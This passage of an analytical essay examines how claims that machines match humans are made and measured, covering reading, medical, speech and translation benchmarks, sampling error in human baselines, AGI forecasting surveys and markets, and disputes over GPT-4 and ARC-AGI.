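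Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford had already shown, in July 2017, that a high score on SQuAD was poor evidence of the ability to read. They added a sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. One paragraph said that John Elway had played quarterback in a Super Bowl at the age of 38, and the question asked for that quarterback's name. After Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in the "Champ Bowl", a system that had answered correctly changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Across 16 systems, the average score on the partial-credit measure fell from 75% to 36%. People's scores fell by about 13 points on the same test. The systems were older than Alibaba's and Microsoft's, so the experiment doesn't show how far those two systems' scores would have fallen.

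Researchers responded with harder benchmarks. SuperGLUE, released in 2019, combined eight language tasks and had a human baseline of 89.8. In January 2021 systems from Microsoft and Google passed that baseline, Microsoft's with a score of 90.3. The overall score is an average, and Microsoft's system beat people on only three of the eight tasks. Most of its advantage came from one of those three, MultiRC, a reading task in which a question can have several correct answers. Without that task, people would have led 93.1 to 92.3. Simone Tedeschi and colleagues found in 2023 that the designers of such benchmarks had often tested people on a small part of a test set and the machines on all of it.

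### Chest X-rays

Medical claims attracted more criticism, because doctors might act on them. In November 2017 Pranav Rajpurkar, Andrew Ng and colleagues at Stanford announced CheXNet, a neural network that they said detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than radiologists. Ng asked on Twitter whether radiologists should be worried about their jobs.

The team compared CheXNet with four radiologists on 420 X-rays. Nobody had independent proof of which patients had pneumonia, so the team scored each of the five readers by how well it agreed with the other four. On a scale from 0 to 1, CheXNet scored 0.435, above the radiologists' average of 0.387 but below the best radiologist's 0.442. The difference from the average was narrowly statistically significant. The low scores show how little the readers agreed.

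Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, examined the public collection of X-rays used to train CheXNet and found that many of the labels, which a program had extracted from radiologists' reports, were wrong. He also pointed out that doctors diagnose pneumonia from symptoms and tests as well as images. The radiologists in the CheXNet study had no patient histories, so the baseline measured their performance without information they would normally use. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained similar networks on X-rays from several hospital systems. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals they had not trained on. They could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from, which helps a network predict pneumonia when it is more common at one hospital than another.

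### From a test to a task

The same problem arises in speech recognition. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran interviews with Black and white Americans through the speech recognition systems of five companies, including Microsoft and IBM. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, both several times higher than the 5 or 6% that Microsoft and IBM had reported on Switchboard. A benchmark score is evidence about performance on similar material, and the interviews differed too much from Switchboard for its scores to be a good guide.

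A human baseline doesn't solve this problem, because a test that measures people well can measure machines badly. People who can answer questions about a paragraph can normally ignore an irrelevant sentence, so a test for people doesn't need to check that separately, but a test for machines does. This is also a reason to be cautious about the professional examinations that GPT-4 passed in 2023.

The announcements usually claimed more than the papers. Microsoft said in a 2016 press release that its technology recognised the words in a conversation as well as a person does, but the evidence came from one set of American telephone calls. In 2018 Hassan and colleagues wrote that their result would not necessarily hold for other languages or kinds of text, which readers would not have learned from a headline about machines matching human translators. The papers were partly at fault too, since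 several put the broad claim in the title and the qualifications in the text.

Making a test harder can also make it less reliable. Designers often select questions that current models get wrong, and some of those questions have wrong official answers. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that models had failed to classify, have a wrong label. Part of that estimate rests on one person's judgment.

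### How sampling error creates parity

Suppose people in general would answer 92% of the questions on a test correctly, and a machine answers 90% correctly. The machine takes the whole test of 10,000 questions, but paying people is expensive, so the researchers have them answer only 100. On average they will get 92 right, but about 28% of the time they will get 90 or fewer by chance, and the researchers will announce that the machine has matched or beaten people. With 1,000 questions, this would happen only about 1% of the time.

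Sampling error can also hide parity. If people and the machine would both get 90% on the full test, people will still get 93 or more of their 100 sampled questions right about a fifth of the time, making the machine appear at least three points behind.

Claims that define parity as the absence of a significant difference are also easier to make with a smaller sample, because real differences are harder to detect. In the first example, where the machine is really two points worse, a standard significance test on 100 human answers would find no significant difference about nine times out of ten. Microsoft's translation study included a second set of translations, which people had made by correcting Google Translate's output. In two separate rounds, with about 600 ratings of each set, these corrected translations were not significantly different from the professional ones. When the team pooled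 three rounds, with over 1,800 ratings of each set, the corrected translations were significantly worse. Someone who had used only one of the two separate rounds could have claimed parity for them.

A better method is to decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then collect enough data to show that the true difference is smaller. The sample has to be large. At 92% accuracy, reducing the margin of error to one percentage point in either direction takes nearly 3,000 human answers for the baseline alone.

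Adding questions to a test also can't make up for testing too few people. If people's true scores typically differ from the average by four points, a baseline from one person will typically be wrong by about four points, however many questions that person answers. With 16 people chosen at random, the typical error falls to about one point. The 5.1% figure for ImageNet came from only one annotator, though that person labeled 1,500 photographs.

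Recent proposals address both problems. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines used to evaluate AI models and concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support many claims of superhuman performance. They recommended that researchers define the population they mean, test enough of its members, and give people and machines comparable tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. Under this standard, developers should report how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under, and any important differences between their test and the machine's. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared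 three companies' reports from that spring with the standard and found noticeable differences.

Better reporting would help, but it would not have prevented the misuse of the ImageNet figure. The organisers had published both annotators' results, the size of each sample and how much the annotators had practised. Other researchers left these details out when they quoted the 5.1%.

### Later systems and stronger baselines

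Defenders of these claims can fairly reply that the machines had improved greatly and the disputes were about the last few points. The winning error rate on ImageNet fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014. On Switchboard, the best systems' error rate fell from 14% to under 6% in a few years. Even Toral and colleagues, who rejected Microsoft's claim about translation, found its system notably better than Google Translate.

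Many later systems also passed the stronger baselines. Microsoft reached a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard in August 2017, equal to that of IBM's best transcriber. Google's BERT passed the human baseline on both of SQuAD's measures in October 2018, nine months after the headlines. In 2020, Martin Popel and colleagues reported that professional raters who could see the context judged their English-to-Czech system better than a translation agency at preserving the meaning of news articles. The raters still found the agency's translations more fluent.

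The strongest evidence comes from speech recognition. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, had a linguist correct the reference transcripts and fixed several faults in the scoring. An IBM research system then had an error rate of 2.3%, compared with 4.3% and 4.8% for the best two human transcription services they tested. Correcting the transcripts had lowered the IBM system's error rate by nearly two points, much more than the differences disputed in 2016 and 2017. Microsoft's commercial service had an error rate of 4.5% and cost about 3 cents a minute, while the two human services cost $1.25 and $2.75.

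These results make it hard to dismiss the early claims as empty, because machines generally outperformed careful people on these tests within a few years of the first announcement. The results don't answer every objection. IBM's system received recordings already divided into utterances, which made its task easier, and most of the speakers' voices were still in the standard training data.

The stronger baselines also make it hard to date when machines matched people at transcribing Switchboard. 2016 is defensible if the baseline is Microsoft's transcribers, and 2017 if it is IBM's best transcriber. On CallHome, a harder test of the same skill, machines were still well behind people in 2017 by IBM's figures.

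## Forecasts that ask for the date of human-level AI

Human parity on even one narrow task is hard to date in hindsight, but forecasters try to predict the year when machines will reach it on all tasks. Anyone who names a year accepts, at least for the sake of the question, that there will be one. Simon and his contemporaries volunteered their dates. Researchers now survey hundreds or thousands of experts, and forecasting websites update their forecasts daily.

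### What the questions ask

Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a 2012–2013 survey of experts on when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive. They defined HLMI as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The experts gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

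The research group AI Impacts has used the same name, HLMI, for a much more demanding standard. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues told the researchers they surveyed in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that HLMI would exist "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both, they told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

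A question on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, defines "weakly general AI" by four specific tests instead of by tasks and occupations. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) limits its definition of AGI to work that is mainly non-physical.

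| | Compared with | What the machine must do | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, HLMI | A typical human | Most professions | No limit |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Human workers | Every task | Less than people |
| AI Impacts, full automation | Human workers | Every occupation | Less than people |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | A pass mark on each test | Four tests, with one system | No limit |
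| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | The 90th-percentile professional | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Up to five times as much as people |

A machine that did all office work very well but couldn't do plumbing could be AGI under the Institute's definition without being HLMI under AI Impacts' definition. A machine that matched typical people in most professions but cost twice their wages would meet only Müller and Bostrom's definition. Small changes in wording also make surveys hard to compare over time. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that another team repeated an earlier AI Impacts survey in 2019 but changed many questions, including the definition of HLMI.

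Even a careful definition can be used inconsistently. A footnote in the Institute's post describes AGI as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a stricter standard than the 90th percentile. The panel also forecast whether, and when, more than half of its members would agree that such a system existed, rather than when one would exist. This gives the question a way to be settled, but it makes the forecast partly a prediction about experts' opinions, which readers can easily miss. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, critics objected to how the Institute had reported an earlier question of this kind, and the Institute revised its report.

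### Sixty-nine years between two questions

The best evidence that the wording of the question strongly affects the answers comes from the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The combined forecast from 1,714 answers about HLMI was a 50% chance that it would be feasible by 2047. For full automation of labour, the combined forecast from 774 answers did not reach 50% until 2116.

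These dates are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, full automation of occupations should already have arrived or should follow soon after. Yet in all four of AI Impacts' surveys, the forecasts put full automation much later than HLMI. The figures for the latest survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

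| Survey | Every task (HLMI), 50% by | Years ahead | Every occupation, 50% by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

Grace and colleagues assigned questions at random, so the groups who answered the two questions in 2023 should have had similar opinions. That doesn't prove that any individual would have given both dates, because someone who answered the questions side by side might well have noticed the inconsistency and changed one of the dates.

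The researchers say they do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest some possible reasons. Respondents may not see tasks and occupations as so closely connected. Only the HLMI question told them to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Before the question about full automation, respondents also had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

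The instruction about disruption probably explains little of the gap. Disruption alone could move the date from 2047 to 2116 only if respondents thought a long interruption of science very likely. The list of occupations seems a better explanation. It's easy to answer a question about "every task" from a general impression of how fast AI is moving. Someone who has just chosen the hardest job to automate has a specific obstacle in mind, and because the question requires every occupation, their answer depends on that one job. AI Impacts could test this by first asking some people which task will be automated last, then asking them about HLMI.

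Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain the later date differently in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND. They write that full automation requires "economic deployment" as well as capability, but the survey explicitly told respondents to ignore adoption. Elsewhere they quote Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI as if it were the one in the 2023 survey. (Language models drafted most of the review, as it discloses, and its human authors checked it.) These mistakes show how easily a forecast can be cited with the wrong account of what respondents were asked.

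The form of the answer also affects the forecast. Grace and colleagues gave all respondents the same definition of HLMI, but asked half for the year in which it would reach a given probability and the other half for its probability by a given year. The first group's forecasts reached even odds in 2040, 17 years away, and the second group's in 2057, 34 years away.

Forecasts for individual tasks were much steadier. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation 48 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved one year earlier on average. Some of this difference is expected, because nearer dates have less room to move. But of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in 2023 than in 2016, even though HLMI, which covers all tasks, had an earlier one. It is hard to see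 how this could happen if researchers dated HLMI by adding up their forecasts for individual tasks.

### Four tests and an Atari game

Metaculus avoids much of this vagueness by listing what a machine has to do. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* is an early version of the question now called *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). What forecasters first dated as AGI therefore became "weakly general AI". In the early version, a single system has to do all of the following:

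- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, which was for conversation by text alone;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
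- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", so a developer can't just combine four separate programs. It must be able, for example, to explain its answer to an exam question or report on its progress in the game. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The early version describes all four tests as easy for a typical college-educated person, though by definition about three quarters of students score below the required SAT mark.

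In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, wrote that machines had met three of the four requirements. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, leaving only the game. OpenAI released these models in 2020, 2023 and 2025, so by his account the question might have resolved in 2025 if it had not included the game.

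His account is too generous. He names three systems, but the question requires a single one, although GPT-4.5 could presumably do most of what its predecessors could. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reported 77.7% on Winogrande, the set that Metaculus gives as an example, well short of 90%. A model trained on much of the public internet has also probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so a strict judge could fail today's models on the exam because of their training data, however well they do mathematics.

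When one system must pass every test, the date depends on the last test to be passed. That may be the hardest test, or the one that the fewest people are working on. Montezuma's Revenge became a standard problem for game-playing programs because a player has to do many things right before scoring any points. By 2019 a program called Go-Explore, from Uber's research laboratory, could finish the first level, but only after far more than 100 hours of play. Companies that sell language models have little commercial reason to teach them a 1984 video game under the test's conditions. If one of them did so for publicity, the criteria for "weakly general AI" could be met without any change in what AI can do for anyone else.

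Forecasters also found it hard to guess which test machines would pass last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, judged the Turing test the hardest because it was the only one with an opponent trying to make the machine fail. Less than two years later, GPT-4.5 fooled most interrogators in five-minute conversations. A trader in the play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* came closer, betting against it because of the game and the need for a unified system.

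The rule that one system must do everything may matter more than the game. In May 2025, the 61 people forecasting Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) gave a median date of January 2026 for a program that learns the game in under 30 minutes. At the end of August, the median for weakly general AI, which allows up to 100 hours to learn the game, was April 2027. Different people answered the two questions, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

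The same tests could also produce a date that is too early. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that someone could train an existing language model specifically on exam questions, Winograd schemas and the game. The result would be a single network that could explain its answers, so it would meet the tests as worded without being any more general than before.

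Metaculus has a harder question about the "first general AI system". According to Ånestrand's comparison of such questions on LessWrong, the system must pass a Turing test, tests of knowledge and programming, and a robotics test in which it assembles a model car. He found current systems closest to passing the tests of language and reasoning. The date may therefore depend on robotic dexterity, which has little to do with most of the reasons people give for caring about AGI.

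Other forecasts start from these dates. In one Metaculus question, forecasters estimate how many months will pass between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligence, and in October 2026 the median was 28. The count would begin when AI passed the last of the four tests, possibly the Atari game, so the number may be less informative than it seems to people who expect rapid acceleration after human level.

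### Is it always twenty years away?

People have long joked that human-level AI is always twenty years away. The usual evidence for this is a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, which used a collection of 257 published predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a usable date for human-level AI, and more than a third of the 95 placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Sarma and colleagues present this as a known bias of forecasters but note that the dataset is limited.

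Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Katja Grace of AI Impacts found in 2016 that this result came from a misread spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column describing how each person arrived at a date as a record of whether that person was an expert, and they agreed that this was a mistake. The clustering at 15 to 25 years didn't depend on that column, so that finding still holds, but only a minority of the predictions fall in that range. As with the early forecasts, the clustering may also partly reflect who chose to publish.

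Repeated surveys are a better test because the wording stays the same and the organisers count every answer. If experts always placed HLMI twenty years ahead, the predicted date would move one year later each year. In AI Impacts' surveys, it moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. The distance shrank from 45 years to 18, so it was not always in the 15-to-25-year range. The dates for full automation have always been at least 74 years ahead. The joke may fit some of the people who volunteered predictions, but it does not fit the researchers in these surveys.

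The forecast date did move later on Metaculus, over a much shorter period. The median for weakly general AI there was 19 April 2027 at the end of August 2025, 17 October 2027 at the end of October 2025, and 23 June 2028 in June 2026. The date had moved fourteen months later in under ten months, although AI systems were improving quickly. Part of this shift is automatic, since forecasters have to discard early dates once they pass without the event. It is also what one would expect if the missing piece was a test that nobody was in a hurry to pass. By 26 October 2026 the median had moved sharply earlier, to September 2027.

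### The dates as they stood in late 2026

The table gives the most recent figures from the three main sources.

| Who answered | When | What they were dating | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, the same survey | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
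| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | October 2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | October 2026 | First general AI | November 2030 |

The Institute's dates need the most care because they are conditional. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The 2050 date marks a 50% chance only if that happens, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. The conditional probability reaches 75% in 2065, which would put even odds overall in the late 2050s. This estimate is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers. Newspapers that report "experts expect AGI by 2050" leave out the condition, and accounting for it would make the date several years later.

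AI Impacts' figures were more than 18 months old when it published them. Only about 10% of the people it invited responded, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The Metaculus figures are the most recent, but the forecasters are self-selected. Their uncertainty is also wide, with the middle half of the distribution for the first general AI system running from March 2028 to October 2036. A year earlier, the median was June 2033.

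Some people think the date has already passed. Between 1 and 9 October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. The sample is small and may not be typical, but about two thirds of these researchers dated AGI to 2031 or earlier, while the Institute's median expert gave only a 25% chance of AGI before 2039, even if it arrives this century. Much of that difference could come from the definitions, since doing a "wide range" of tasks requires far less than doing nearly all the tasks in every office job.

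### One date or several

Sarma and colleagues conclude that AGI is "a family of related concepts" with different practical implications, rather than one well-defined threshold. These concepts include doing most economically valuable work, matching an educated adult across cognitive abilities, automating AI research, and changing the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They also distinguish between the first existence of a capability, its widespread use, and its effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

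They don't think definitions explain all the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still forecast very different dates. So forecasters who clarify the wording will still disagree, but their argument will be more useful.

One proposed explanation for the earlier dates on forecasting sites is that their questions have concrete criteria, which are narrower and so easier to meet. This accounts for most of the difference between Metaculus and the surveys. But adding a required test can only delay the date, and a narrow test that nobody is trying to pass can delay it for a long time.

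There is still a good case for asking for a single date, because a forecast with a definition and a date can turn out to be wrong, unlike many claims about AGI. The 2026 *State of AI Report*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its nine predictions for the following year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report gave no definition, although it regularly grades its own predictions and had just graded the previous year's ten as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Nobody can grade "AGI 2027" without first supplying a definition.

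Repeating a survey question is also useful, even if the question is flawed. AI Impacts' two dates are decades apart, but both moved much earlier after 2022. Wording that stays the same between surveys can't easily explain that change, so the change is better evidence about researchers' opinions than either date is.

Dated forecasts have also revealed a bias that vague ones would have hidden. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He included his own forecasts from March 2025, which were too slow. In a smaller example from spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the length of the longest software tasks that an AI model would complete 80%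 of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median forecasts were between three and four hours, but METR published a result of three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

But those successes came from questions about particular measures over a year or two, and they don't show whether forecasters can date AGI well. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments tie their plans to observable events, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own, and treat forecasts of AGI as scenarios to prepare for. Forecasting sites could similarly collect a date for each test as well as one for the whole list. On the weakly general AI question, people who don't care about Atari games could then ignore the date for that test and use the other three.

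## Claims that language models are generally intelligent, 2023 to 2025

From March 2023, several well-known researchers and commentators argued that AGI had already been built, contrary to the usual assumption of forecasters who try to predict when it will arrive.

Deep Blue and Microsoft's transcriber and translator each did one job, but a large language model will attempt any task that a user can describe in words. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text across a vast amount of writing. The same model can then translate a letter, repair a program and answer a legal question, although nobody built it specifically for those tasks. People therefore began to claim that a machine was generally intelligent, not only that it matched humans at some skill.

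Generality is harder to check than a single skill. Nobody has a list of all intellectual tasks, and no sample of them is obviously fair, so the verdict depends heavily on which tasks the tester thinks to include.

The models in these disputes are now well behind the best. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index. OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126 on this index, the leading model of December 2024 scores 142, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 167.

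### Sparks of AGI

Eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). They had been experimenting with an early version since 2022, mostly by thinking up unusual requests and studying the answers. In *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, Metz (2023) describes a request for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested spacing the eggs out in three rows on the book and resting the laptop on them. The team also asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

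A drawing of a unicorn persuaded Bubeck. GPT-4 could produce only text, so he asked it to write a program that would draw one, and the result was crude but recognisable. The team then deleted the code that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to restore the horn, which it did. In an interview for Microsoft's *AI Frontiers*, Bubeck said that GPT-4 "really understands what is a unicorn" and that he had never expected to live to see what he would call a real artificial intelligence.

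Bubeck and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. They acknowledged that it was poor at complex planning and that their own approach was subjective and informal. A critic quoted in Metz's article, which Khaleej Times reprinted, criticised them for the informal approach they had admitted to. Bubeck and his co-author Peter Lee said they had been unsure how to describe the model's behaviour and settled on "sparks" because they thought the word would capture other researchers' imagination.

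Other researchers could not repeat the work because the Microsoft team had used a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet adjusted to avoid hate speech and misinformation. Microsoft told The New York Times that the public version was less powerful. Someone who got a worse drawing of a unicorn from the public model therefore couldn't tell whether the paper's claims were exaggerated or the model had changed.

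OpenAI kept GPT-4's training data secret. In *Pride goes before destruction, a haughty spirit before a fall*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that without the data nobody could test whether the model was reasoning or had already seen similar problems. He also cited the computer scientist Ernest Davis's point that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training data, so a new question might not stay new for long.

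GPT-4's placement of the horn is the best answer to this objection, since a model that had only memorised a drawing program would have no obvious way to find the head in altered code. But the team chose which examples to print, so the example is good evidence only that GPT-4 could do this at least once. It doesn't show how often GPT-4 could do it, or how people would have done on the same requests.

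Marcus also asked whether a calculator or ELIZA might count as an early, incomplete AGI. The calculator is a poor comparison because nobody can give it a new kind of task, but he was right that the phrase has no stated limit. Bubeck and colleagues did not name a score that GPT-4 had to reach or a group of people it had to match, so it is hard to say what result would have proved them wrong. In Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said that the paper showed "some interesting phenomena" and then made "some really over-the-top claims", which seems about right.

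### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI itself made a much more precise claim when it released GPT-4. It announced "human-level performance" on a range of professional and academic exams, and said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". This was the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. It is marked out of 400, with half the marks from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written work.

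GPT-4 scored 298 on the bar exam, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for the written half. States set their pass marks between 260 and 272, according to Fast Company Middle East, so this would have passed in all of them. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, investigated the source of OpenAI's "top 10%" figure. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source. The figure seems to have come from a chart for the Illinois bar exam of February 2019, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

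Most people who take the bar exam in February failed it the previous July. The median February score is about 264, much lower than the July median of about 282. Martínez therefore recalculated GPT-4's percentile against other groups of test-takers.

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers (the probable basis of OpenAI's claim) | about 90th | | |
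| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a normal distribution. For people who passed, Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead of the 45th. The researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. But he is surely right that a group made up mostly of people who have already failed represents test-takers in general poorly.

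The score barely differs between the rows, so nearly all the difference in percentile comes from the group GPT-4 is compared with. OpenAI wrote of "test takers", for whom the 62nd to 68th percentile is a fair range. The 45th percentile applies to a different claim, that GPT-4 does as well on the exam as people who go on to become lawyers.

GPT-4 still appears to have passed the bar exam. Martínez reproduced its multiple-choice score but found several problems with how the researchers had graded its written answers. Even so, GPT-4 would have failed in the strictest state only if its written score had been below 114, at least 26 points lower than reported. It is less clear what a pass shows about a model. Martínez notes that people take the exam without books, whereas GPT-4 had been trained on so much text that it was in effect taking an open-book exam. The questions also have little in common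 with lawyers' daily work.

### Generality without excellence

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, a former director of research there, argued in their October 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that AGI had arrived. They agreed that language models were not qualified to be lawyers or doctors, whatever their exam scores, and that the models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. But they argued that these were faults in a general intelligence, and that only a superintelligence would be free of faults.

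Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that earlier AI systems did one task, or a set of tasks that engineers had fixed in advance. The new models could handle almost any topic, many kinds of task, dozens of languages, and images as well as text. Most importantly, the models could take instructions. A user can invent a task, describe it or give a couple of examples, and the model will attempt it with no further training. Their example is a request for "equiantonyms", which they define as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

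This argument keeps a boundary but moves it from human level to the line between narrow and general systems. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wanted to rate how capable a general system is with a "multidimensional scorecard" instead of a yes or no, and they expected scores to rise smoothly.

They attributed some apparent jumps in ability to the scoring, citing work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, its average score is p¹⁰. The score rises from about 0.1% to 11% as p goes from 50% to 80%, and then to 60% as p reaches 95%. The same progress would look gradual if the model got credit for each correct digit.

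Marcus and Davis replied within weeks in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). They reported that even Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who had helped coin the term AGI, thought their opponents had lowered the standard for AGI. They also pointed out that graphics chips and the World Wide Web had gained many new uses without becoming intelligent. That comparison is a little unfair, because people had to write new software for each of those uses, while a language model needs only a description of the task.

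Their better objection was to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that the models "can perform competently at pretty much any information task" that people can do in words and that somebody can score. Marcus and Davis answered that this was plainly false. The models of 2023 could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers, follow the rules of chess or write a biography without making things up. Marcus also doubted that they could cross-examine a hostile witness.

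The dispute matters because a system can't be general without being competent. ELIZA replied to any sentence typed into it, so if attempting a task were enough, it would have counted as general in 1966. A general system has to do many tasks adequately, and somebody has to decide what is adequate. This problem doesn't arise for ENIAC, because a computer only has to run its programs correctly. For essays or legal advice, the obvious standard is human performance, which again raises the questions of which people and how many tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right that something new had happened, and they described it well, but they still faced the problem of setting a level of competence.

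### ARC-AGI and OpenAI's o3

François Chollet had tried to measure generality more directly. In 2019, while working at Google, he argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new. His benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which an unstated rule, such as filling in every enclosed shape, turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Solving the puzzles requires almost no knowledge, and each has its own rule, so memorised answers should be of little use.

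GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports results at two settings. Before choosing what to submit for each puzzle, o3 made 6 attempts at the first setting and 1,024 at the second, which used about 172 times as much computing power.

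| Attempts per puzzle | 100 semi-private puzzles | 400 public puzzles | Estimated cost per semi-private puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 82.8% | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 91.5% | $4,560 |

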